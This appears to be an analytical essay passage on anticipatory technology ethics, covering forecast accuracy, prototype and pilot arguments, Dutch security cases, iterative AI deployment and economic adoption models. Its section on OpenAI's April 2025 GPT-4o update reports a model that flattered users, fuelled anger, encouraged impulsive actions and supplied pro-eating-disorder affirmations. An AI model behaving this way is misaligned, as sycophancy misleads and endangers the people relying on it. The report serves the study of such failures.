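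She allows an exception for the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption. Organisations are already preparing safer codes, and she thinks the threat may be severe enough to justify forecasting it early. She leaves the conditions for such exceptions to later research. The exception matters because the scale measures how much people can know about a technology, while the need for foresight also depends on how bad the outcome could be.

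The scale also does not remove Collingridge's dilemma, because it recommends the most general questions at the stage when engineers could most easily change the design. A study of the visions behind quantum computing may show whose interests they serve, but it is unlikely to help an engineer decide what to build differently.

### How accurate technology forecasts are

An ethical forecast usually depends on a technological one. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), a US study of the ethics of military technology by the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, concludes that technological forecasts are usually inaccurate and that the errors are large. It bases this conclusion on the history of technology and on individual examples, rather than on a calculated error rate. In one example, the planners of the ARPANET, the forerunner of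 the internet, expected that people would mostly use it to run programs on distant universities' computers. Assessing that use would not have revealed the ethical problems of social media.

The study attributes the errors to the number of things a forecaster has to get right. The science must be sound, which ruled out the unlimited energy that promoters of cold fusion promised Congress in 1989. The product must work outside the laboratory and outperform its rivals. People must also accept it. The US Department of Defense held back a weapon that repels crowds with a painful microwave beam, apparently in part because the public might have seen it as an instrument of torture. Finally, people may use a product in ways its designers never intended.

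A detailed forecast is usually wrong even when each part of it is plausible. Suppose that a forecast harm depends on five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the same kind of harm may come about in several ways. If there are three independent routes to it, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 42%. An ethicist will therefore be right more often about the kind of harm, such as a loss of privacy, than about the particular product that causes it.

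The study still recommends looking ahead, arguing that a systematic search finds more issues than no search, and that people who have thought about many problems can respond faster to one they did not expect. These are good reasons to prepare for a range of outcomes, but much weaker reasons to stop a project because of one forecast.

The error rate for ethical forecasts cannot be inferred from the rate for technology forecasts, because a forecaster may correctly predict a product but not whom it will wrong. The evidence on the accuracy of ethical forecasts consists mostly of examples. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar lists several warnings about digital technology that he thinks went too far. Some writers predicted that AI-generated text and images would by themselves destroy democratic institutions. Others,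 including Cass Sunstein by Lazar's account, thought that the internet would inevitably shut people into echo chambers. Some people also feared that advertising aimed at individuals would turn citizens into puppets, but Lazar cites research that found modest effects, if any. He chose these examples to illustrate a mistake, so they do not show how common the mistake is.

### What people write when asked to look ahead

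Some research funders and AI conferences have asked scientists to describe the wider effects of their work. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) analyses why this is difficult, using the example of deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) in an election. A researcher may be wrong about how quickly false stories spread online, an error that more reading or an expert could correct. She may also fail to consider social media at all, a form of ignorance that is harder for her to notice. Whether a particular deepfake spreads widely also depends partly on chance, and further study cannot remove that uncertainty. The paper also suggests that researchers may prefer to predict benefits because they gain from appearing useful.

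*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) cites earlier work that similarly found that scientists tend to describe only the positive effects of their research or simply propose education and outreach. The study instead used responses from paid online workers who had read descriptions of 765 algorithms used by US government bodies. Five workers rated each algorithm's potential to harm society and explained their ratings. Barnett and Diakopoulos trained a model to remove explanations that did not justify the rating, and analysed the remaining 2,560. The workers raised issues in many areas of society, as well as specific concerns such as privacy and bias. Each additional worker added new topics, though the gains had begun to level off by the fifth. A small crowd can therefore broaden a list of possible impacts cheaply, but the study did not measure how many of those impacts occurred.

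Developers often write nothing about the risks of their AI models. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024, 14% had a section about risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template's standard text in place. Only about 2% of all the cards named any risks. Asking developers to foresee risks evidently achieves little when nobody checks what they write.

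Companies have also used prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to forecast when products would be ready. Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using these markets to forecast a technology's ethical outcomes. One reason may be that bettors need a result they can all verify by a set date. They can agree on whether a product went on sale in June, but probably not on whether it reduced its users' autonomy.

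Software can help developers think of harms. Farsight, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for reports of past incidents that resemble the AI application a developer is working on. It also suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. *RiskLens* (2026) describes related tools, including AHA!, which generates examples of how a system's failures might affect different people, and BLIP, which collects the unwanted consequences of digital technologies from online articles. *RiskLens* itself uses a new product's technical and practical features to rank past incidents by relevance. Such tools can remind developers of what has already gone wrong elsewhere, but they probably help less with unprecedented harms, which have no incident reports. To test the tools' accuracy, researchers would have to record the harms that developers list with and without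 them, and wait to see which ones occur.

### Predicted AI harms and recorded incidents

Little research compares predicted AI harms with the harms that followed. Rao and colleagues come fairly close to doing this. They sorted three sets of data into the same seven categories: 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, 967 risks that researchers had described in academic and industry frameworks, and 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. In the model cards, developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These were also common in the incidents, at 27% and 24%. The table shows the other five categories as shares of each set.

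| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Both groups gave malicious use less attention than its share of the incidents, and developers hardly mentioned it. Rao and colleagues suggest that malicious use is hard to anticipate because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. But researchers wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harm more than four times as often as it appears among the incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as far-sighted, since such harms develop slowly and newspapers are less likely to report them. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers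 had exaggerated these dangers.

The study measures what people pay attention to, which is only loosely related to how accurate they are. For example, a developer who often writes about bias may be right every time. Many of the incidents had happened before the developers and researchers wrote their lists, so some of the apparent predictions may describe problems they already knew about.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' risk disclosures with later AI incidents, using 24 types of risk. Companies that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study had suitable filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In 55% of these cases, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand, and in 50% it did not disclose it afterward either.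 The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

The proportion of incidents that companies missed depends on what counts as a correct warning. It falls from 50% to 42% if incidents are sorted into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any harm from AI is enough. Vague warnings easily meet that last standard, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Research on cybersecurity shows how warnings can become less informative. Companies' disclosures were once somewhat related to later breaches, but became less so after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to report the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it.

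These results reflect what companies disclose more than what they foresee. A company may foresee a harm to the public and leave it out because investors would not lose money, so the low figure for social harms does not show that nobody foresaw them. It does suggest that regulators cannot rely on documents written for investors to learn about such harms.

Incident records also have faults. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two use different definitions, and the OECD's monitor may count an incident several times if newspapers return to it. Many harms never reach the news, which *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also lists among the main limits of incident-based research. Neither Rao's comparison nor Allmendinger's counts the predicted harms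 that never happened, and without that number nobody can calculate how often ethical forecasts about AI are right.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that much ethical writing about nanotechnology depended on speculation. According to de Jong, Nordmann complained that ethicists "foreshorten the conditional" by starting with a claim such as "if this technology becomes possible, then it will raise this problem" and then treating the problem as if it already existed.

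"Grey goo", an old fear about nanotechnology, illustrates the mistake. If engineers built microscopic machines that copied themselves out of ordinary matter, and some escaped, they might consume every living thing. An ethicist may reasonably study this claim, but if she goes straight to asking how governments should prevent grey goo, she has skipped the question of whether anyone could build such machines.

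The chance of harm from a technology is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. Foreshortening the conditional amounts to setting the first number at one. If the technology has a 2% chance of arriving and would then have a 50% chance of doing harm, the overall chance of harm is 1%, but someone who forgets the "if" will treat it as 50%. Nordmann worried that, as a result, ethicists spend their limited time on unlikely problems and neglect pressing ones. De Jong's finding about quantum sensing is a small piece of evidence that this happens.

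Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethical debate should not be restricted to technology that already exists. She argued that studying possible futures is important and feasible, and that people can do it to plan or to examine the assumptions behind those futures, as well as to predict. Her reply seems right, since nobody can choose between possible futures without considering some that will not happen, but it does not show how much effort an unlikely future deserves.

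Armin Grunwald replied to Nordmann in 2010 that thinking about possible futures helps people reflect on the present. He later argued that visions of a technology give it meaning and influence the debate about it, whether or not they come true. For example, investors and governments may act today on a promise of unlimited computing power. An ethicist can therefore criticise the promise for its present effects without assuming it will be kept. This approach avoids the mistake Nordmann criticised, but it is less useful for finding out whether a finished product would hurt someone.

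The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2009 Nordmann and Arie Rip accepted that ethics needs some speculation, provided that it is responsible. To keep it responsible, Lazar suggests that ethicists consider only plausible extensions of present systems, in a society much like the present one, and identify features that make a harm more likely instead of predicting how everything will turn out. Such a forecast remains conditional. Low probability is not always a reason to dismiss a scenario, because a 1% chance of a catastrophe may deserve more attention than a likely nuisance. Nordmann's objection is therefore strongest against ethicists who don't estimate how likely their scenario is, or who cannot say what anyone should do differently because of it.

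### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even a good record of past forecasts would be hard to interpret, because people may act on a warning and prevent the harm. Hans Jonas made this point in defence of prophets of doom, and Lazar applies it to machine learning. Researchers warned that software trained on biased data would discriminate against disadvantaged groups when organisations used it to make decisions. Lazar thinks the harm so far has been less severe than readers of those warnings might have feared. He credits the researchers, who demonstrated the bias, developed ways to reduce it and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

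On this account, the prediction looks exaggerated because it helped prevent the harm. But there would also be less harm than predicted if the warning had been false, or if something else, such as slow sales or an unrelated law, had reduced the harm. Lazar argues for his explanation but does not measure how much discrimination the researchers prevented. The harm has not disappeared either, since discrimination and toxic content still made up 27% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues analysed. If defenders of anticipatory ethics treat every harm that fails to appear as a success, no evidence could count against them.

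One way to test Lazar's explanation is to check whether anyone changed course because of the warning. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps between their systems' error rates for different groups after an independent audit measured and published those gaps. This supports his explanation much better than a low number of incidents does, although it covers only the audited systems. His explanation would be much weaker if companies had fixed the fault before the warning, or had ignored the warning and no harm had followed.

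Comparing people who acted on a warning with people who did not is even more informative. Suppose ethicists warn that software that prioritizes hospital patients will rank those who speak little English too low. Twenty hospitals install a correction and twenty do not. If the software ranks 4% of these patients too low at the hospitals with the correction and 12% at the others, the warning was probably true and the correction worked. If the figure is 4% in both groups, the warning was probably false, or at least the correction was unnecessary. The hospitals that ignored the warning may differ in other ways, so it would be better to choose at random which hospitals get the correction first. But if the warning is credible, leaving some patients unprotected to gather evidence may be unethical.

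Researchers can sometimes avoid that problem by running the uncorrected software on old records, where its mistakes affect nobody. For this they need a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes, such as "without a correction, the software will rank these patients too low at least 10% of the time". They can test the warning about biased machine learning this way because they can run a biased model before anyone relies on it, but they cannot test a warning about grey goo because there is no machine to run. They can only partly test many warnings about autonomy or democracy, because the harm depends on how people behave once they have the technology, which old records do not show.

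## The argument that prototypes are needed first

Old records cannot show what people will do with a technology they have never had. Supporters of building prototypes first therefore argue that some of the knowledge an ethical assessor needs comes only from use, so a rule requiring every answer beforehand would be impossible to follow. They say developers should build working versions early, try them on a small scale and develop good practice from the results.

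As stated, the argument covers prototypes and pilots, but people also use it to defend general release. Using a technology may reveal unforeseen purposes, failures that occur only in real settings, changes in people's values, and the practical know-how that makes up best practice. Whether the argument justifies general release depends on how much use it takes to learn each of these.

### Trial and error

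Van de Poel traces the argument to several thinkers who distrusted large plans. Karl Popper, whose view of error Collingridge followed, argued for piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their mistakes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that planners cannot gather and process enough information to work out the best policy in advance, so they usually have to "muddle through" in small steps. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about technical risks, added that attempts to anticipate and prevent dangers often reduce resilience, the ability to cope with dangers that nobody anticipated. For example, a hospital that spends its whole safety budget on the failures it has predicted may have no staff free to notice a different one.

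The American philosopher John Dewey extended the experimental method to morality, treating moral principles as hypotheses to test in new situations rather than as fixed rules. Suppose a hospital adopts the principle that software may rank patients as long as a nurse can overrule it. If a trial shows that busy nurses almost never overrule the software, the principle does not protect patients and the hospital needs a better one.

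Popper and Lindblom explain why people cannot know all the facts before use, and Dewey explains why they may not know the right rules either. But a trial can test a principle only if people already agree on what would count as failure. The hospital has to care about wrongly ranked patients before it can learn anything from the trial. To run the trial decently, it also needs some principles from the start, such as not deceiving the patients.

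These writers recommend small steps because people can survive and correct a small mistake. Their work therefore supports pilots much more than releasing a new product to everyone at once, which is closer to the sweeping change that Popper opposed.

### Unforeseen uses

The planners of the ARPANET and the designers of cookies did not foresee how others would use their inventions. Testing a prototype in-house would probably not have helped, because builders tend to use a thing as they intended it to be used. Outsiders with their own purposes are more likely to find new uses for it.

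In June 2020 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began giving developers and researchers access to its early language models through an interface on which they could build applications. About two years later, it wrote that it had learned how people use and abuse such models, and that it could not have gained these insights without real-world deployment. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, and it did not compare its findings with what a careful forecast would have produced, but the claim is plausible. The access that began in 2020 was closer to a pilot than to a general release.

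A pilot is usually needed to discover unforeseen uses, and it works best when the participants resemble the eventual public and can use the technology as they like. Some uses appear only after deployment because they depend on how many other people have the technology. For example, a pilot of a social network with fifty members would not show that people could use it to start a nationwide rumour.

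### Failures in real settings

A prototype can reveal many failures without affecting anyone. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for closer inspection. The designers remove ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The network may still learn to behave as if it followed a biased rule, even though nobody wrote such a rule and nobody can find it by inspecting the network. The designers could not have found this bias before building the network, but they could look for it by running the finished network on old tax returns. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend introducing such systems incrementally, only once they reach a minimum level of safety, and monitoring them throughout their life cycle.

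Security failures are harder to find because they depend on someone trying to cause them. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and Dechesne point out in *Security-by-Experiment* (2015) that ordinary tests check whether a system does what it should. A tester can confirm that a secret message reached the right person, but not that nobody else read it. The paper describes three Dutch technologies whose introductions amounted to social experiments, though they were generally not designed as experiments.

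Dutch municipalities began using electronic voting machines in the early 1990s, and the authorities did not re-examine the risks afterward. In 2006, when Amsterdam became one of the last to adopt them, opponents formed a pressure group, bought some machines and took them apart. They showed that anyone with access could replace the chips that held the counting program, and that poorly secured storage might give outsiders that access. More or less by accident, they also found that a radio antenna could pick up signals revealing how a person voted. The authorities suspended certification of the touch-screen machines before that year's elections. A commission then proposed a machine that would print each vote on paper for separate counting. But experts concluded that the radio problem would affect any device on which voters chose a candidate, and the Netherlands gave up electronic voting.

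The public transport chipcard, the OV-chipkaart, came into use gradually between 2002 and 2012, and its manufacturer kept the encryption method secret. In 2007 German researchers worked out part of the method from the chip itself, and in 2008 researchers in Nijmegen found two ways to extract the keys, which let them read and clone cards. The operator's central computers could still detect a cloned card when someone travelled with it. The researchers told the government and the manufacturer, and planned to publish seven months later. The manufacturer sued to stop publication and lost. The operators gradually replaced the chip with one that used standard, public encryption.

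In 2008 the Dutch government proposed to make smart electricity and gas meters compulsory. The meters would send electricity readings every quarter of an hour and gas readings every hour to the network operators, who would pass them on to energy suppliers. Some suppliers had already installed smart meters for customers who asked, but the objections came mainly from people who analysed the proposed legislation. The privacy regulator demanded changes, and the Consumer Union concluded in a report that the meters threatened the privacy of the home and family life. The Senate rejected the bills in 2009. An amended version allowed voluntary pilots in selected neighbourhoods, and in 2014 parliament approved a wider voluntary rollout.

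In the smart-meter case, people found a serious normative risk by reading a proposal, before the compulsory rollout could begin. The pilots taught them little more about it, because a pilot can reveal only what its organisers measure. These organisers studied whether the equipment worked and how to encourage households to save energy. As far as Pieters and colleagues could find, they did not ask participants about privacy or test the new privacy requirements.

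The voting machines and the chipcard are probably weaker evidence for learning by use than they seem. Their weaknesses came to light after rollout, but the campaigners needed only a few machines to find them, and the researchers only a few cards. A prototype would probably have been enough if somebody hostile or inquisitive had been allowed to examine it. General use mainly gave people a motive to look, because larger systems attract more attackers and critics.

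Developers can supply that motive earlier. They can hire penetration testers to break into a system, publish its code, or pay a "bug bounty" to anyone who reports a flaw. These methods miss some flaws, partly because testers cannot think of every attack, and may also teach real attackers. Still, they show that better prototype testing could have revealed much of what Dutch voters and passengers learned from deployment. A pilot is needed to find failures that depend on tired staff, noisy wards or awkward routines. Deployment is needed only to find failures that depend on scale or are too rare for a pilot to catch.

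### Changes in values

Techno-moral scenarios are meant to predict how a technology will change people's values. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried to observe such a change as it happened. They studied online discussions about Google Glass to find out how people described privacy once they considered glasses that could record whatever the wearer saw.

The study addresses a version of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns values as well as effects. If a technology changes the standards people use to judge it, those who assess it early may use standards that people will later abandon, while those who assess it late use standards it has already influenced. Kudina and Verbeek addressed this by studying a device that had drawn public attention but was not in general use.

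Kudina and Verbeek found people giving privacy new meanings in response to Google Glass. Someone in a café, for example, has always known that strangers might glance at her, but she rarely had to decide whether she had a claim against being silently recorded from the next table. With Glass, people had to put such expectations into words. Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making". They offer their method as a modest form of anticipation based on evidence, using the prototype to improve foresight rather than replace it.

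The evidence is limited because the online commenters were self-selected and most had probably never worn the device, which Google had released only to selected users. The discussions show which new meanings of privacy people proposed, but not which ones the public would have adopted after years of living with Glass. However, because most commenters had probably never worn it, the study is good evidence that a prototype can start a change in moral ideas without widespread use, as long as the public can see it and argue about it. Finding out whether the change lasts requires a long pilot or deployment.

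However, deployment is a poor way to study values because it changes the people who will judge the result. Observation could show that people no longer objected to being recorded, but not that they were right to stop objecting.

Glass also harmed or worried people who had no part in the trial. *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) cites an April 2014 survey in which 72% of the public objected to the device because of privacy concerns, and mentions several reports of people attacking wearers. It argues that the device was a way to profit from data about its wearers and anyone within their view. The wearers had chosen to take part and Google gained the knowledge, while bystanders bore much of the loss of privacy. Keeping a pilot small reduces the number of bystanders affected, but those who are affected still have not agreed to it.

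### Practical know-how

Best practice includes skills that people can't learn from a description. A nurse who works with software that ranks patients learns which of its mistakes are common, when to check a patient herself, and how to explain to a family why someone else went first. The software's designers could write guidelines for this, but they would be guessing until somebody tried to follow them.

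The Dutch smart-grid pilots gave people a chance to learn in this way. Network operators were used to controlling components from the centre, so they neglected the privacy of households. The households were not used to thinking about the flow of electricity at all. Pieters and colleagues think both groups could have used the pilots to work out how their roles and responsibilities were changing, if the pilots had been designed for that purpose.

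"Responsible disclosure" in computer security is a practice of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker first, allows a reasonable time for repairs, and then publishes. The general idea is easy to state in advance, but how much time is reasonable depends on how quickly the maker can fix the flaw. A company can send out a software patch in days but cannot replace millions of chipcards at short notice. The Nijmegen researchers allowed seven months, based on their judgement of a particular product.

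People can learn some of this from a prototype, especially in a realistic simulation, but most of it needs a pilot because the skill involves colleagues, customers and routines as well as the device. General release is rarely necessary, though a practice that worked on one ward may need trials in several hospitals before it counts as best practice. The knowledge can also go out of date, especially with AI, because software changes so often that lessons from one version may not apply to the next.

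### Iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a version of this argument for iterative deployment, in which it releases increasingly capable models, learns from how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company now expects AI progress to be continuous, so that people can learn about the next system from the current one. It concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a harmless system could instead suddenly become a world-changing one, experience with the harmless system would teach little, and developers should treat present models with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it reasoned this way earlier, when it initially withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

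According to this argument, early release teaches developers about misuse and faults, and also gives society time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emphasises adaptation. In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that society and technology evolve together and that people need time to understand and integrate each level of capability. He now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the company's most important discoveries.

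The argument depends mostly on the expectation that later models will resemble earlier ones. But OpenAI says that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and Altman expects the behaviour of AI to become harder to predict as the technology advances. He is right that this is a reason to learn from use, but it also weakens the argument, because people learn less about the next model from releasing the current one if the two are less alike.

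The case for adaptation depends on how much harm people suffer while society adapts. OpenAI compares AI to the car, which it says became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around it, such as seat belts. Collingridge used the same example to show how hard a technology is to correct once everyone depends on it. Both descriptions are accurate. Societies did adapt to the car, but seat belts became standard only decades after mass motoring began, and many people died in the meantime.

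Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in this account, and argued that its reasoning favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The dispute is about the burden of proof. If a company learns by releasing its products, and only strong evidence of danger can prevent a release, it will tend to get that evidence by exposing people to the danger.

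OpenAI's documents contain limits that answer part of this criticism. For models with unacceptable risks, the company says it may test in secure settings, restrict access to trusted users, or release something the AI has produced instead of the AI itself. Altman says iterative deployment is not the only safety strategy, and expects periods when developers must solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the proposal would require safeguards before each step up. The company's present position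 therefore combines learning from use with resolving some questions first.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An incident from April 2025 shows how iterative deployment works. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through before release.

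| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model's behaviour felt in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
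| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release process. When the testers' unease conflicted with the favourable numbers, OpenAI relied on the numbers.

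The A/B test was a pilot, and it failed because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people often like flattery. Adding more users would have made the estimate of their approval more precise without revealing the fault. Training had a similar weakness because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

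Problems became obvious soon after release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a conversation in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the rollout began.

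Few technologies allow a correction this fast. OpenAI could do it because the model ran on its own computers, staff were watching the early signals, and they had the authority to withdraw the update. The rollback still could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice during those days.

Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite OpenAI's discovery that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI calls this one of its biggest lessons and says it had not seen as much of this use even a year earlier. This unforeseen use made flattery more dangerous than it would be in a tool for writing code. But the use had grown over the preceding months, so OpenAI could have learned about it by studying how people used earlier versions, without releasing the faulty update.

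The sycophancy was a known risk that a suitable test of the prototype might well have caught. OpenAI's remedies mostly move assessment earlier. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates with volunteers first. At the same time, it maintained that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems.

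About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, which the Longterm Wiki preserves. A product with that many users is a deployment, even though OpenAI learns from each model and might describe it as a prototype for the next one. The distinction matters because the argument for prototypes relies on mistakes being small.

### What only general release can reveal

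Some failures are too rare to appear in a small trial. Suppose that a chatbot's advice seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A one-week pilot with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. With 300,000 users, the chance rises to 95%, and the pilot would harm three people on average. Releasing the chatbot to 500 million people would make a case practically certain, but would harm about 5,000 people in the first week. A large pilot would reveal the problem almost as reliably while harming far fewer people, provided that someone was looking for it. General release is better at revealing a failure only when the failure is much rarer than this or affects people whom the pilot leaves out.

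Other effects exist only at scale. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* (Asveld, 2016) gives the example of biofuels in the European Union. In 2003 the EU required suppliers to blend biofuels into ordinary fuel, and a later directive required member states to get 10% of their transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. Most states relied on fuels made from edible crops. Critics suspected that if farmland produced fuel, farmers elsewhere would clear forests to grow the missing food, which could release enough carbon to make biofuels worse for the climate than petrol. No pilot could have settled this, because the crops for a single refinery have no measurable effect on world farming. Widespread use provided better evidence, though it is still disputed.

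By then farmers and fuel companies had invested in the crops. The European Commission proposed to cap the contribution of food-based biofuels at 5%, but member states and the industry resisted. The Commission raised the cap to 7% and left the effect on land out of its carbon accounting. Only four member states had supported including it. An industry representative argued that stricter rules would be unfair to those who had already invested. Asveld calls this a lock-in, in which governments learned about a harm but could only partly act on it.

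General release can reveal effects on whole markets, habits and institutions that smaller trials cannot, but by the time those effects are known, the technology tends to be too entrenched to change easily. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends general release as a way of learning. OpenAI could restore an earlier model in a day because nothing yet depended on the new one, but a government cannot restore a forest or withdraw a subsidy so easily. The argument from use therefore gives developers a good reason to build prototypes and run pilots before they have answered every ethical question. To justify general release, they would also have to show that they could not learn the same thing from a smaller trial, and that they could still act on a bad result.

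## What economic models say about waiting and learning by use

A government that allows general release of a technology may learn about its harms too late to act on them, but one that holds the technology back gives up the benefits and may learn nothing. Economists have modeled this tradeoff mathematically. Two recent models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover harm.

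### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more. Waiting has option value if new information will arrive and people cannot undo the act. If no information is coming, the decision will be just as hard next year, and people will have lost a year of benefits. If they can easily undo the act, they can usually go ahead and stop when bad news arrives, unless they expect to lose too much before then. For example, a hospital that can cancel its patient-ranking software at a month's notice has less reason to wait for next year's study than one that must first dismiss the nurses who do the ranking now.

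*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares three choices. A company that deploys at once earns money from today's technology but cannot recover the cost of installing it. A company that waits can still choose later but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A company that runs a pilot learns this at a limited cost and leaves the main decision for later. According to the paper, a series of decisions counts as an option only if the company's losses are limited and it will face a real choice later, so a pilot that managers intend to expand whatever happens has no option value.

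### Gradual adoption when time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster damages every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For instance, once schools depend on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models even if they harm students' learning.

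Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is mildly good news. Let *p* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is. While nothing happens, *p* falls according to Bayes' rule:

d*p*/d*t* = −λ*p*(1 − *p*)

A sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. If both technologies suit the sector equally well, the rule is:

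*N* − *O* > *p*λη × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)]

*N* and *O* are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains by using the new one now. On the right, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *p*λη is the expected yearly rate at which it becomes unable to do so. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is the old technology's future output, growing at rate *g*, plus the net damage from the new technology, growing at rate *G*, both discounted at rate *r*. The damage is *d* times the new technology's output.

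As *p* falls and *N*'s advantage over *O* grows, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those that have the least potential for damage. Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster, *p*, at 20% and its average arrival time, if it is coming, at 20 years. Half the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. With these figures, *p* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. By their formula, no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40.

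If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a permanent trap does far more harm than a short delay. When they replace growing damage with fixed damage in their *Online Appendix* (2024), adoption becomes much faster, and higher growth speeds it up.

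The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they say such figures are hugely uncertain. The more important assumption is that *p* falls at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They justify this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their model, early adoption therefore raises output and brings risks but does not speed up learning. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave this to future work.

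### Faster adoption when use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes this assumption. In a draft of the article, Gans (2024) describes a planner who decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner's chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period equals that period's use as a share of full use. The planner is certain to discover the harm at full use, has a one in ten chance at a tenth of full use, and has no chance if nobody uses AI.

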